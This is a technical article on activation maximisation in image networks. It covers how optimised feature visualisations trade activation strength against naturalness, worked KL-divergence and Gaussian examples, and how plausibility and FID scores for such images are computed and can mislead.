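# Activation strength versus realism in images optimised to excite a neural network's units

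## How an image is optimised to excite one unit of a network

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one quantity inside a trained network, such as the score for the class "bell pepper", and a program changes an image in many small steps to make this quantity as large as possible. The finished picture is called a feature visualisation. Researchers offer such pictures as evidence of what a network has learned. For example, if the picture made for the bell-pepper score is full of shiny green skin, the score probably depends on shiny green skin.

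The harder the program pushes the score, though, the less the picture tends to resemble the photographs the network learned from. Without any restraint, it usually ends up close to coloured static. The static excites the unit, but it may have little to do with how the network processes an ordinary photograph of a pepper, which is normally what the researcher wanted to know.

One could avoid the problem by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping the few that excite the unit most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, give several reasons not to rely on photographs alone. The most telling is that a photograph contains many things at once, so if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. An image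 optimised from noise to excite that unit should contain only what raises its response, plus whatever the method itself introduces.

### Units, logits and probabilities

An image classifier takes in an image's pixels and outputs one score per class. A colour image 224 pixels square is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network runs that list through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the ones before, and the last layer outputs the raw class scores, called logits. Most of the networks in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so they output 1,000 logits.

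A unit is any single number in the network that one can try to maximise. It may be a logit, the output of one neuron, or the combined output of a channel (one pattern detector applied at every position of the image). It may also be a feature that a second model has extracted from many neurons. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to such features.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Writing a_i for the logit of class i,

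p_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j).

Every class's logit appears in the denominator, so optimisation can raise p_i either by raising the logit of class i or by lowering the others. For example, if a classifier has three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 67%. Lowering the other two logits to −4 and −5 raises that probability to 99.7%, even though the first logit is still 2.

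This is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit. They tried the probability as well and got poorer pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give the same reason twelve years later, but it may not be the whole story. The gradient of the probability with respect to the image x is

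∂p_i/∂x = p_i (∂a_i/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂a_j/∂x).

The image starts as noise, and with 1,000 classes the probability p_i may be one in a thousand or much less. The gradient is then close to zero, and the optimisation makes little progress. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues leans towards this explanation and recommends the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient lacks the factor p_i. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also suspected that the softmax is hard to optimise through. But an equivalent of the logarithm worked no better for them than the plain probability, and they continued to use logits.

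Optimising a logit has a drawback too, because the image may not show what is particular to the target class. An image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite the "impala" logit strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and nothing in the objective guarantees that the "hartebeest" logit is the highest.

### Climbing the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Activation maximisation does the reverse. The program starts from an image of random noise, x₀, and runs it through the network to get the activation a(x₀) of the chosen unit. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, then gives the gradient: for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. The program moves every pixel a small distance accordingly,

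x_{t+1} = x_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t,

where ε is the step size. It repeats this a few hundred or a few thousand times, until the activation passes a threshold or the steps run out. Each step is small, but all 150,000 numbers move at once, and each moves in the direction that raises the activation.

The survey shows the result for the bell-pepper output of CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet network AlexNet. The network classifies the finished image as a bell pepper, and no person would. So researchers add a second term to the objective:

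x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)].

Here R(x) is the regulariser, a number that is small for images with some property typical of photographs and large for images without it. The weight λ sets how much R(x) counts relative to the activation. At λ = 0, only the activation counts. As λ grows, the program accepts a larger loss of activation for the same reduction in R. At very large λ, it returns the image with the lowest R, often a flat grey field, whichever unit was chosen.

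People often choose λ by eye. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a model that predicts human brain activity. They set the penalty's weight to 0.001 because it was the smallest value at which they saw noise-like texture recede while broad shapes stayed. The choice of R is also a compromise, because a regulariser that matches the structure of natural images is hard to find, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, and people use proxies instead. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still starts from the general form of the objective to picture what the neurons behind a prediction encode.

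### Four ways to restrain the image

The oldest restraints are penalties on the pixels. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the pixel values, measured from the average training image, and so pulls every pixel towards that average. This amounts to assuming that photographs follow a Gaussian distribution around the mean image, which is a very crude description of them. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises static heavily and smooth areas not at all. Blurring the image slightly after each step has much the same effect without an explicit penalty term. All smoothing of this kind weakens real edges along with the noise, because an edge is also a large difference between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but preserves their borders, reduces this problem somewhat.

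With random transformation, the program shifts, crops, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step and computes the gradient on the altered copy. This in effect maximises the average activation over many slightly different views. A pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops working after a shift of three pixels, but an eye or a wheel still excites it. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8, and crop the padding. *SALVE* still combines such transformations with the L2 and total-variation penalties.

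The third restraint changes the numbers that the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of striped waves, some broad and some fine, and one can store a coefficient for each wave instead of a brightness for each pixel. The program then optimises these Fourier coefficients, z, and an inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ turns them back into an image:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where w is a fixed list of weights, larger for broad waves than for fine ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Every image remains reachable and the objective is the same as before. The difference lies in speed. The weight acts once when the gradient passes from the image back to the coefficient, and again when the new coefficient becomes part of the image. A plain gradient step therefore moves a wave of weight 10 a hundred times as far as a wave of weight 1 with the same gradient, and broad shapes form before fine noise does.

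*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that the choice of coordinates matters, even with the same objective, because the activation has many separate peaks and the coordinates affect which one the program climbs. The weights are essential because without them the Fourier transform only rotates the space of images, and plain gradient ascent takes the same path. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise but print their algorithm without weights, so any gain there presumably comes from the random transformations in the same loop. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their version is a true regulariser or only reaches the same result faster. It seemed to reduce fine noise with every other restraint switched off, but the activation also kept improving as they added steps, so the optimisation had not finished. Other versions put a hard limit on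 the spectrum. Bladon and Bent allow only a 64 by 64 grid of coefficients for a 256 by 256 pixel image, which rules out the finest detail, and the 2023 method of Fel and colleagues fixes part of every coefficient in advance.

The last restraint is a learned prior: a second network, trained on real images, that keeps the result realistic. In the version that the 2019 survey describes at most length, a generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the program searches for the code:

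h* = argmax_h [a(G(h)) − λR(h)].

The gradient runs back through the classifier and then through the generator to the code. Because the generator was trained to produce images that look like ImageNet photographs, a small change in the code alters many pixels together, and the resulting images have natural colours and whole objects. More recent work uses diffusion models for the same purpose. One concern is that viewers can no longer tell which network a given detail came from. Nguyen and colleagues share this concern but also found some evidence against it. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the images they then synthesised through an ordinary generator also had swapped colours. This generator therefore preserved at least one unusual feature of the classifier. However, a colour swap is a large and uniform change, so the test is weaker evidence about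 subtler peculiarities.

### From 2009 to 2017

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on very small images, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. Their only constraint was to keep the image's norm (its overall magnitude) at the dataset average by rescaling after each step. They started from nine different random images per unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They also compared activation maximisation with drawing samples from a generative network while holding the unit on. The samples looked more like the data, while the maximised images looked more like parts or features. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended in similar patterns, and the team doubted that a simple description of a unit would hold for larger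 images.

Simonyan and colleagues extended the method to full-sized photographs in 2013, using an L2 penalty and a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images. Their optimised images contained recognisable parts of the target object, often repeated several times within one image. They did not report how confidently the network classified these images.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested how confident AlexNet could be about images that no person would recognise. An evolutionary algorithm that altered single pixels reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it found static-like images above 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A second algorithm evolved small formulas that produce regular patterns, and it reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Real validation photographs had a median of 60.3%, or 86.7%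 where the network got the class right. Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99%.

The supplement to that work includes an early measurement of how much the network's confidence falls when the images are constrained. With an L2 penalty, the gradient-ascent images became more recognisable and average confidence fell to 98.591%. With stronger blurring, some images were clearer, but many classes never reached 99%. These figures are all softmax probabilities, so the fooling images did not necessarily have higher logits than photographs. Some of the confidence may have come from low scores for the other 999 classes.

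Researchers soon developed regularisers to restrain the optimisation. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several because earlier images had been hard to recognise. In 2017, Olah and colleagues ordered the methods by strength, from no regularisation through frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors to real dataset examples. They presented this order as a trade-off rather than a ranking by quality. Weak regularisation keeps out features that merely accompany the cause of a response, but its images are less connected to how the network behaves in real use. Strong regularisation gives realistic images but lets the accompanying features back in.

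### Activation, plausibility and realism

Disputes about these images often confuse three quantities. The activation reached is the target unit's value on the finished image, and it measures how well the optimisation worked. Plausibility is how close a single image lies to real images of its class in some network's feature space. Distributional realism is how well the statistics of a whole set of visualisations match those of real photographs, and it is usually measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The fooling images from 2014 produced very high confidence but did not look at all plausible to people. Five hundred near-copies of one good photograph of a shark would each be plausible, but they would be unrealistic as a set because photographs of sharks vary.

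Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify two ways a picture can fail as evidence. It may look so unlike natural images that people cannot interpret it, or it may look natural but hardly activate the feature it is supposed to explain.

One target in Bladon and Bent's brain-model study was the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. The optimised images contained eyes, noses and jaw lines in all five runs. Bladon and Bent take this as a sign that the model has learned the region's preference rather than merely fitted its training data, though they add that the model need not be treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. The predicted response to the grey version of the image was +0.339, roughly four times the +0.080 for a photograph of a face, but the comparison used only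 one portrait. A colour version reached +0.343, but it also had an overlay of fine texture, which Bladon and Bent think accounts for part of its response.

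## Why a stronger response tends to cost naturalness

A model with two numbers per image is enough to show why exciting a unit more strongly takes an image further from photographs. It also shows that only some of this departure is necessary for a high response. The rest comes from the route that gradient ascent takes through the space of images, and it can be thousands of times larger than the necessary part.

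### The cheapest way to raise the average response

Let p be the natural image distribution and a(x) the activation of a unit on the image x. Suppose a researcher wants a set of images whose average activation is m, higher than the average over photographs, and wants the set to stay as close to p as possible. KL divergence can measure the closeness. For a set of images with distribution q, it is

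KL(q‖p) = the average over q of log(q(x)/p(x)),

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as samples from q become easier to tell from photographs.

The closest distribution is the tilted one,

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the average of exp(βa(x)) over natural images. Tilting leaves every natural image possible but makes the strongly activating ones more common. The number β sets how much more common, and the researcher picks the β that brings the average activation to m. To see that nothing does better, take any other q with the same average activation and split the logarithm in two at q_β:

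KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z(β).

The terms βm and log Z(β) are the same for every such q. KL(q‖q_β) is never negative, and it is zero only if q is the tilted distribution q_β. The lowest possible KL divergence from the image distribution is therefore βm − log Z(β). Zhou and colleagues prove this for any unit and any image distribution, provided Z(β) is finite.

Now assume that images are Gaussian with covariance Σ, measured from the average image, and that the unit is linear, a(x) = w·x. Here w lists how sensitive the unit is to each coordinate of the image (it is unrelated to the frequency weights above). Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(βw·x) moves its centre from zero to βΣw and leaves its shape alone. Over natural images the activation has variance s² = wᵀΣw. The tilted distribution then has average activation βs², so β must be m/s², and log Z(β) works out as β²s²/2. The cost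 is

βm − log Z(β) = m²/s² − m²/(2s²) = m²/(2wᵀΣw).

Doubling the gap between a unit's average response and its natural average quadruples the divergence from the distribution of natural images. The divergence is half a nat when the gap is one standard deviation, 2 nats at two standard deviations, and 50 nats at ten.

### A worked example with two directions

In a simple example, each image has two uncorrelated coordinates. The first is the strength of a coarse pattern, such as a gradual change from light to dark across the picture. It has variance 100, so its typical size in photographs is around 10. The second is the strength of a fine pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. It has variance 0.01, so its typical size is around 0.1. The unit adds the two coordinates, so w = (1, 1), and the target activation is 10.

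The formula gives a minimum loss of naturalness of 100/(2 × 100.01), or about 0.5 nats. The centre of the distribution moves to (9.999, 0.001), so nearly all of the response comes from the coarse pattern. Such images are ordinary, since about one natural image in six has an activation of 10 or more.

The gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so gradient ascent from the zero image instead raises both coordinates equally until the image reaches (5, 5). There, the coarse value is only half a standard deviation from the average, but the fine value is 50 standard deviations away.

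Pricing this image takes some care, because the KL divergence of a single image from a continuous distribution is infinite. A fairer comparison is to add the same image x to every natural image and ask how far the whole distribution has moved. That cost is ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is also how much the log density falls between the average image and x. For (5, 5) it is

½ (25/100 + 25/0.01) ≈ 1,250 nats.

So 0.5 nats of the loss were unavoidable, and roughly 1,249.6 came from moving in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. Equal weights are the worst case for these two variances, but even if the unit is only a tenth as sensitive to the fine pattern as to the coarse one, gradient ascent ends near (9.9, 0.99) and loses about 50 nats, or 100 times the minimum.

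The image (5, 5) accurately shows w, since the unit is equally sensitive to a change of one in either coordinate. But it is misleading about how the unit responds to photographs, because half of the activation it produces comes from the fine pattern, which accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in the unit's response over photographs. The image (9.999, 0.001) better shows what changes the unit's response on ordinary images, because it reflects both the unit's weights and the statistics of photographs.

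### Why units respond to patterns that photographs barely contain

The example assumes that the unit is sensitive to the fine pattern. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show why training may leave such a sensitivity in place even if it serves no purpose. They studied networks with one hidden layer, training only that layer's weights, on data confined to a linear subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a weighted sum of training examples. If no example has any component in some direction, no step changes the weights in that direction, and they keep their random starting values.

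The leftover sensitivity is large. Suppose ℓ of the d input directions are unused and k of the m hidden neurons are active on an input from the subspace (here m is a count, not an activation). Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient in the unused directions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)). With half the neurons active and nine tenths of the directions unused, this bound is about 0.47. The same paper also proves that, when there are enough unused directions, a fairly small step within them is likely to flip the network's decision.

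Real photographs lie only approximately in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%. The remaining directions carry a little variance, so training presumably still changes the weights there, but slowly. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, reduced the leftover sensitivity. Training a classifier to resist small perturbations targets this sensitivity more directly.

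The network's architecture also contributes. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues pointed to pooling and strided convolutions, which shrink the network's representation of the image from layer to layer. When a gradient passes back through these operations, some pixels systematically receive larger values than their neighbours, forming a checkerboard pattern that gradient ascent adds to the image at every step. Olah and colleagues thought this was an important part of the explanation but did not claim to understand the patterns fully.

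Some sensitivity to fine patterns may also be useful to the network. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier evidence that networks can generalise well using high-frequency features that people do not recognise. If so, part of what looks like static in an optimised image would correspond to something the network uses on photographs. We cannot tell how much from the two-direction model, because gradient ascent would amplify the fine pattern whether or not the network used it. A pattern's strong presence in an optimised image is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

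### What rescaling the frequencies repairs

The Fourier method described earlier, which gives broad waves larger weights than fine ones, has a counterpart here. We can write each coordinate as its natural standard deviation times a new number, so that x = (10z₁, 0.1z₂), and let the program adjust z. The gradient with respect to z is (10, 0.1), and converting the step back into x multiplies by 10 and 0.1 again. The coarse coordinate now moves 10,000 times as fast as the fine one. At an activation of 10 the image is (9.999, 0.001), which is the shift that reduces naturalness least for that activation.

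| How the program reaches an activation of 10 | Image | Cost in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent on x | (5, 5) | 1,250 |
| Gradient ascent on x with an L2 penalty | (5, 5) | 1,250 |
| Gradient ascent on z | (9.999, 0.001) | 0.5 |
| Adam on z | (9.90, 0.099) | 0.98 |

The L2 penalty does not change the direction of the best image, which is still a multiple of w, because it penalises a departure of 5 equally in the fine and coarse patterns. A larger penalty only makes the image fainter. A penalty of ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is stronger in directions where natural images vary less, would lead to the shift that loses the least naturalness for a given response, whichever coordinates the program used.

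Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient. With a constant gradient, both entries of z therefore move at the same speed, which cancels one of the two multiplications. The result loses about twice the minimum amount of naturalness, but less than a thousandth of what ascent on the raw coordinates loses.

Variances of 100 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 10,000, which is realistic for images. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a power spectrum spanning about four orders of magnitude in patches of 128 by 128 pixels.

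Rescaling works perfectly here partly because the unit is linear. A linear response has no peak, so where the program stops depends entirely on the route it takes. A real unit's response has peaks, and as Olah and colleagues noted, changing coordinates alters the steepest direction without moving the peaks. A long enough optimisation could therefore still end at a peak where the image is noisy. Rescaling also uses only the variance of each frequency, and photographs have much more structure than that.

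### Why the most probable image is not a typical one

Even if the regulariser matched the distribution of natural images perfectly, the program would still return a single image, the one that best combines activation and naturalness. Zhou and colleagues point out that this image is the mode of a distribution, its point of highest density, and that in a space with many dimensions the mode can look nothing like a typical sample.

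Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads very slightly more often than tails. The single most probable sequence of tosses is all heads. Yet anyone who saw a long run of heads would suspect a fault, because real sequences contain nearly equal numbers of heads and tails. Each mixed sequence is slightly less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them.

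The same holds for Gaussian images. If a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is rescaled so that each of its 150,528 coordinates has a standard normal distribution, the density is highest at zero, the average image. But in a typical sample the squared coordinates add up to about 150,528, so the norm is near 388, and it rarely differs from that by more than 2. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that puts the chance of a sample having less than half the typical norm below e^(−21,168). The log density at zero is about 75,000 nats higher than at a typical sample, but there is so little volume near zero that samples almost never fall there.

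If we tilt this distribution towards a linear unit until the unit's average activation is ten standard deviations above its natural average, samples have norms of about 388.1, hardly different from before. They would look like ordinary images in which the unit's preferred pattern is somewhat stronger than usual. The mode of the tilted distribution has a norm of 10 and contains only the preferred pattern, as a faint trace on the average image.

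Turning up the contrast does not help. Stretching the mode to a norm of 388 would give it the right length but raise its activation from 10 standard deviations to 388. Theis argues that matching the density of typical samples is probably necessary for realism but clearly not enough. For Gaussian noise, matching the density fixes only the norm and leaves the pixels as correlated as they were. An appendix to *StressDream* (2026), a work on steering video models, accordingly describes a typical sample by many statistics that all lie close to their expected values. Zhou and colleagues show that running the optimisation many times with random differences only scatters images around the mode, unless the differences are about as large as a typical sample.

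The mode also depends on the coordinates. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero. If the same outcomes are described by y = e^(−x), the density is equal at every value of y, so there is no longer a single mode. KL divergence does not change under such a change of coordinates, which is one reason to measure lost naturalness by how far a distribution of images has moved rather than by the density of a single image.

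Whether this atypicality is a defect depends on what researchers want to learn. They hoped optimisation would produce images containing only what excites the unit, but such isolated patterns did not appear in the network's training data. Studying how the unit behaves among the usual variety of photographs requires samples from the tilted distribution, which a 2026 method based on a diffusion model tries to draw.

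### What the Gaussian model leaves out

Photographs are not Gaussian. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe brightness that changes slowly within an object and jumps at its border, and they argue that classification relies on relations among more than two pixels. A covariance matrix describes only relations between pairs of pixels. An image could therefore lose only half a nat of log density under the Gaussian model and still contain no edge or object that a person would recognise. No rescaling of frequencies removes this part of the avoidable loss.

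The quadratic cost is also specific to the Gaussian. According to *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017), almost any linear filter whose weights sum to zero has a response distribution on natural images with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so extreme responses are more common than under a Gaussian. Correlations between pixels cannot explain this shape, because any linear response to a correlated Gaussian is itself Gaussian (*Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, 2010). The same paper gives a density for the suitably scaled difference Δ between neighbouring pixels that falls off roughly as exp(−|Δ|).

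If the response is distributed that way, high activations require much less divergence from natural images. An average of ten standard deviations requires about 11 nats instead of 50, and an average of twenty requires about 25 instead of 200. Doubling the activation then slightly more than doubles the divergence.

Heavier tails would weaken the law further. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the same trade-off in language model training, where a learned reward takes the place of the activation. They prove that if the score's tail is heavier than every exponential, some distribution reaches any given average score with a KL divergence from the original distribution arbitrarily close to zero. Such a distribution leaves nearly all samples unchanged and gives a tiny fraction of them enormous scores. For images, this would mean a set of ordinary photographs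 plus a few extreme ones, and its high average would not be representative of most of its members.

Strictly, this cannot happen with images, because pixel values have a limited range and so a continuous unit's activation has a maximum. Zhou and colleagues use this limit to argue that Z(β) is finite in practice. Where Z(β) is finite, one part of the Gaussian result holds for every unit: raising the average activation reduces naturalness at a rate of β nats per unit of activation, and β never falls as the target rises. Above the natural average, a stronger average response therefore always reduces naturalness, by an amount that depends on the tails.

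Units are not linear either, although many are piecewise linear. A network built from ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero) divides the space of images into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The two-direction model describes a single region. When the image crosses into another region, w changes, and training does not control what w becomes in regions without training images.

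Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that almost any input, if multiplied by a growing number, eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the network's confidence approaches 100%. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights, but it does not hold for every kind of classifier. Networks that compare an input with stored examples give the classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from all of those examples.

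Pixel values are limited to the range between black and white, so images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to them. They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, but a search close to such images still found confident predictions. Unnatural images can evidently produce high responses without being arbitrarily far from the training data.

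### A measured case in a model of the brain

The images Bladon and Bent optimised for the face area show the trade-off in a real network. Their predicted response was 0.339, about four times that of a face photograph (0.080). A line drawing of a face reached 0.039, and random noise −0.020. The objective also subtracted the average response of the rest of the cortex, so optimising for the face area alone could probably have produced a stronger predicted response.

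The comparison between grey and colour best matches the two-direction model. Colour gave the program three times as many numbers to adjust, but the response rose by only 0.004, or about 1%, and the image acquired a pink and teal tint along with its overlay of fine texture. If the texture supplies part of the response, as Bladon and Bent think, the face contributes less than it does in the grey image, even though the totals are nearly equal. Likewise, (5, 5) and (9.999, 0.001) have very different contents but the same activation, so such images can't be distinguished by activation alone. However, Bladon and Bent judged the texture by eye and did not measure how much of the response would remain without it.

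They also tried starting at a low resolution and adding finer detail later, which settles the broad shapes first. The face area's response rose from 3.59 to 13.33 times the average response of the other regions. This agrees with the idea that the program goes in unhelpful directions when it has access to fine detail early on. The ratio is unreliable, though, because some regions respond negatively, so the average in the denominator can be close to zero. The repeated run with the highest response did not clearly produce the most face-like image.

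We canntell how much of the fourfold excess was unavoidable, because the formula m²/(2s²) requires s, the spread of the predicted response over many photographs, which cannot be estimated from a single portrait. If some photographs of faces reach 0.3, an optimised image at 0.339 need not be far from natural.

A high predicted response may also be accurate. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used a different brain model to optimise images for chosen regions of the visual cortex, then showed them to people in a scanner. The images reliably drove activity in the targeted regions. Bladon and Bent have not yet tested their own images on people, so it is unknown whether a real face area would respond more strongly to them than to a face.

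## How plausibility and FID are computed for synthetic images

The values in nats above were exact because the two-coordinate model has a known image distribution. There is no known formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers judge how natural a visualisation is by running it through a trained network and comparing its features (the numbers that some layer of the network outputs) with those of real photographs. The plausibility score does this for one image, and FID does it for a whole set. Both depend heavily on the choice of network and layer, so published values are hard to compare.

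### Distance to the nearest photograph

Suppose Fel and colleagues want to score a visualisation x of the class "white shark". They pass x through a network and record its features φ(x) at an intermediate layer. They do the same for ImageNet photographs x₁, x₂, … of white sharks. The score is the distance to the nearest one:

plausibility(x) = min_j ‖φ(x) − φ(x_j)‖.

Lower is better. A score of zero would mean that, at this layer, the visualisation is identical to some real photograph.

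The idea comes from Deep-KNN, which Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) designed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* to detect images that belong to none of the classes a classifier knows. Deep-KNN searches the whole training set and, on ImageNet, uses the distance to the 1,000th nearest image. Plausibility uses the distance to the nearest image in one class, so one odd photograph in that class, such as a mislabelled picture, can make a similar visualisation look plausible.

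Sun and colleagues also divide every feature vector by its length before measuring distances. Suppose two shark photographs have feature vectors of length 10 that point 70 degrees apart, so the distance between them is about 11.5. A nearly blank image has a feature vector of length 1, at right angles to both. Its distance from either photograph is about 10, so it is closer to each shark than the sharks are to each other. After normalisation, the sharks are 1.15 apart and the blank image is 1.41 from each, so the sharks are closer to each other. Unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors. In the ImageNet experiments, normalisation reduced the rate at which such images were mistaken for familiar ones by 61.05%.

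The plausibility scores in the main benchmark of Fel and colleagues run from 1,097 to 1,933. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so these scores can't be distances between normalised features unless someone multiplied them by a large constant.

Without normalisation, a strong response can raise the score by arithmetic alone. Suppose the features come from the last layer before the logits of the network under study. The logit is then a(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where w holds the weights for the class and b is a constant. For any photograph x_j of the class,

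a(x) − a(x_j) = w·(φ(x) − φ(x_j)) ≤ ‖w‖ ‖φ(x) − φ(x_j)‖.

If the visualisation's logit exceeds that of every photograph in the class by Δ, its plausibility score is at least Δ/‖w‖. For example, if the visualisation's logit is 50, the highest logit among the photographs is 30 and the weight vector w has length 2, the score is at least 10, however natural the picture looks. Fel and colleagues mention only "intermediate layers", so the bound may not apply directly to their figures. But anyone who finds that stronger activation goes with worse plausibility should check how much of the relation is built into the measure.

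The units of the plausibility score are unclear even within the paper that reports it. One method applied to FlexiViT, a vision transformer, scores 1,473 in the benchmark and 571.68 in a later experiment. A second method's score drops in nearly the same proportion, from 1,815 to 673.3, while the FIDs hardly change. A different layer or scaling would explain this. Neither table includes scores for held-out photographs of each class, which would make the plausibility scores interpretable.

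A low score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Using features from a normally trained classifier, Sun and colleagues set a distance threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The same threshold accepted an average of 54.68% of images from four collections that share no classes with ImageNet. The rate was 10.9% for close-up textures and 78.15% for one collection of scenes. Such distances may therefore be better at rejecting texture-like visualisations than natural-looking pictures of the wrong thing.

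### The two terms of FID

To compute FID, one passes a set of photographs and a set of synthetic images through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and records the 2,048 features just before the logits. Each set then has an average feature vector, μ₁ for the photographs and μ₂ for the synthetic images, and a covariance matrix, Σ₁ or Σ₂. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

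where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those averages and covariances, which means the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move the points of one Gaussian to turn it into the other.

The mean term, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², is large when the synthetic images have, on average, too much or too little of some feature. For example, if every visualisation has far more fine texture than a photograph, the features that respond to texture have a higher average. The covariance term is large when the features' variances or correlations differ from those in photographs. If two features each have variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 in photographs and 0 in the visualisations, this term is 0.42.

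With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is a standard deviation. Suppose that the feature has the distribution N(0, 1) over real images and N(0, 0.1²) over visualisations. The averages agree, so

FID = 0 + (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

Every visualisation is close to a real image. With 1,000 photographs, the nearest one to a typical visualisation is about 0.001 away. New photographs would on average be more than twice as far from their nearest neighbour, because some of them fall in the tails of the distribution, where photographs are sparse. Individually, the visualisations are therefore more plausible than real images, but as a set they have only a tenth of the spread of real images.

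A set with the distribution N(0.9, 1) would also have an FID of 0.81. It varies as much as the reference set, but every image is shifted by the same amount. FID alone therefore cannot distinguish unnatural images from images that are merely too alike.

FID can also be zero for a very unnatural set of images, because it uses only averages and covariances. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, describe a way to construct a set that matches both. With 2,048 uncorrelated features of variance 1, it places each synthetic image about 45 standard deviations from the average on one feature and at the average on all the others. If every feature has equal numbers of images at +45 and −45, FID is exactly zero. The nearest-photograph distance would not reveal the problem either, because with equal variances it depends only on the length of the feature vector, and 45 is a typical length.

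### Five hundred images and 2,048 features

Fel and colleagues computed each FID between 500 visualisations, one per class, and images from ImageNet's validation set. They describe FID as a comparison with natural images of the same category, but FID requires a covariance, which can't be estimated from one image per class, so they presumably pooled the classes.

When images from all classes are pooled, FID's covariance term compares their total spread, which comes from differences both between classes and within them. Suppose each source contributes a variance of 1 to one feature, so the feature's standard deviation over all real photographs is √2. If every visualisation had the average feature value of its class, the standard deviation over the visualisations would be only 1, and FID would be (√2 − 1)², or about 0.17. A set with one random photograph per class would have the right standard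 deviation, √2. FID can therefore be higher for perfect class averages than for random photographs, but it doesn't measure whether a method would produce varied images of the same class.

A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has a rank of at most 499, so the visualisations appear not to vary at all in at least 1,549 of the 2,048 independent directions. This can badly distort FID. For example, suppose the features were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1. The expected FID between 500 randomly drawn real photographs and the true distribution would be about 2,140. But 500 copies of one image whose features are all average would get a better (lower) score of 2,048. The distortion is smaller in practice because Inception features have much more variance in some directions than in others.

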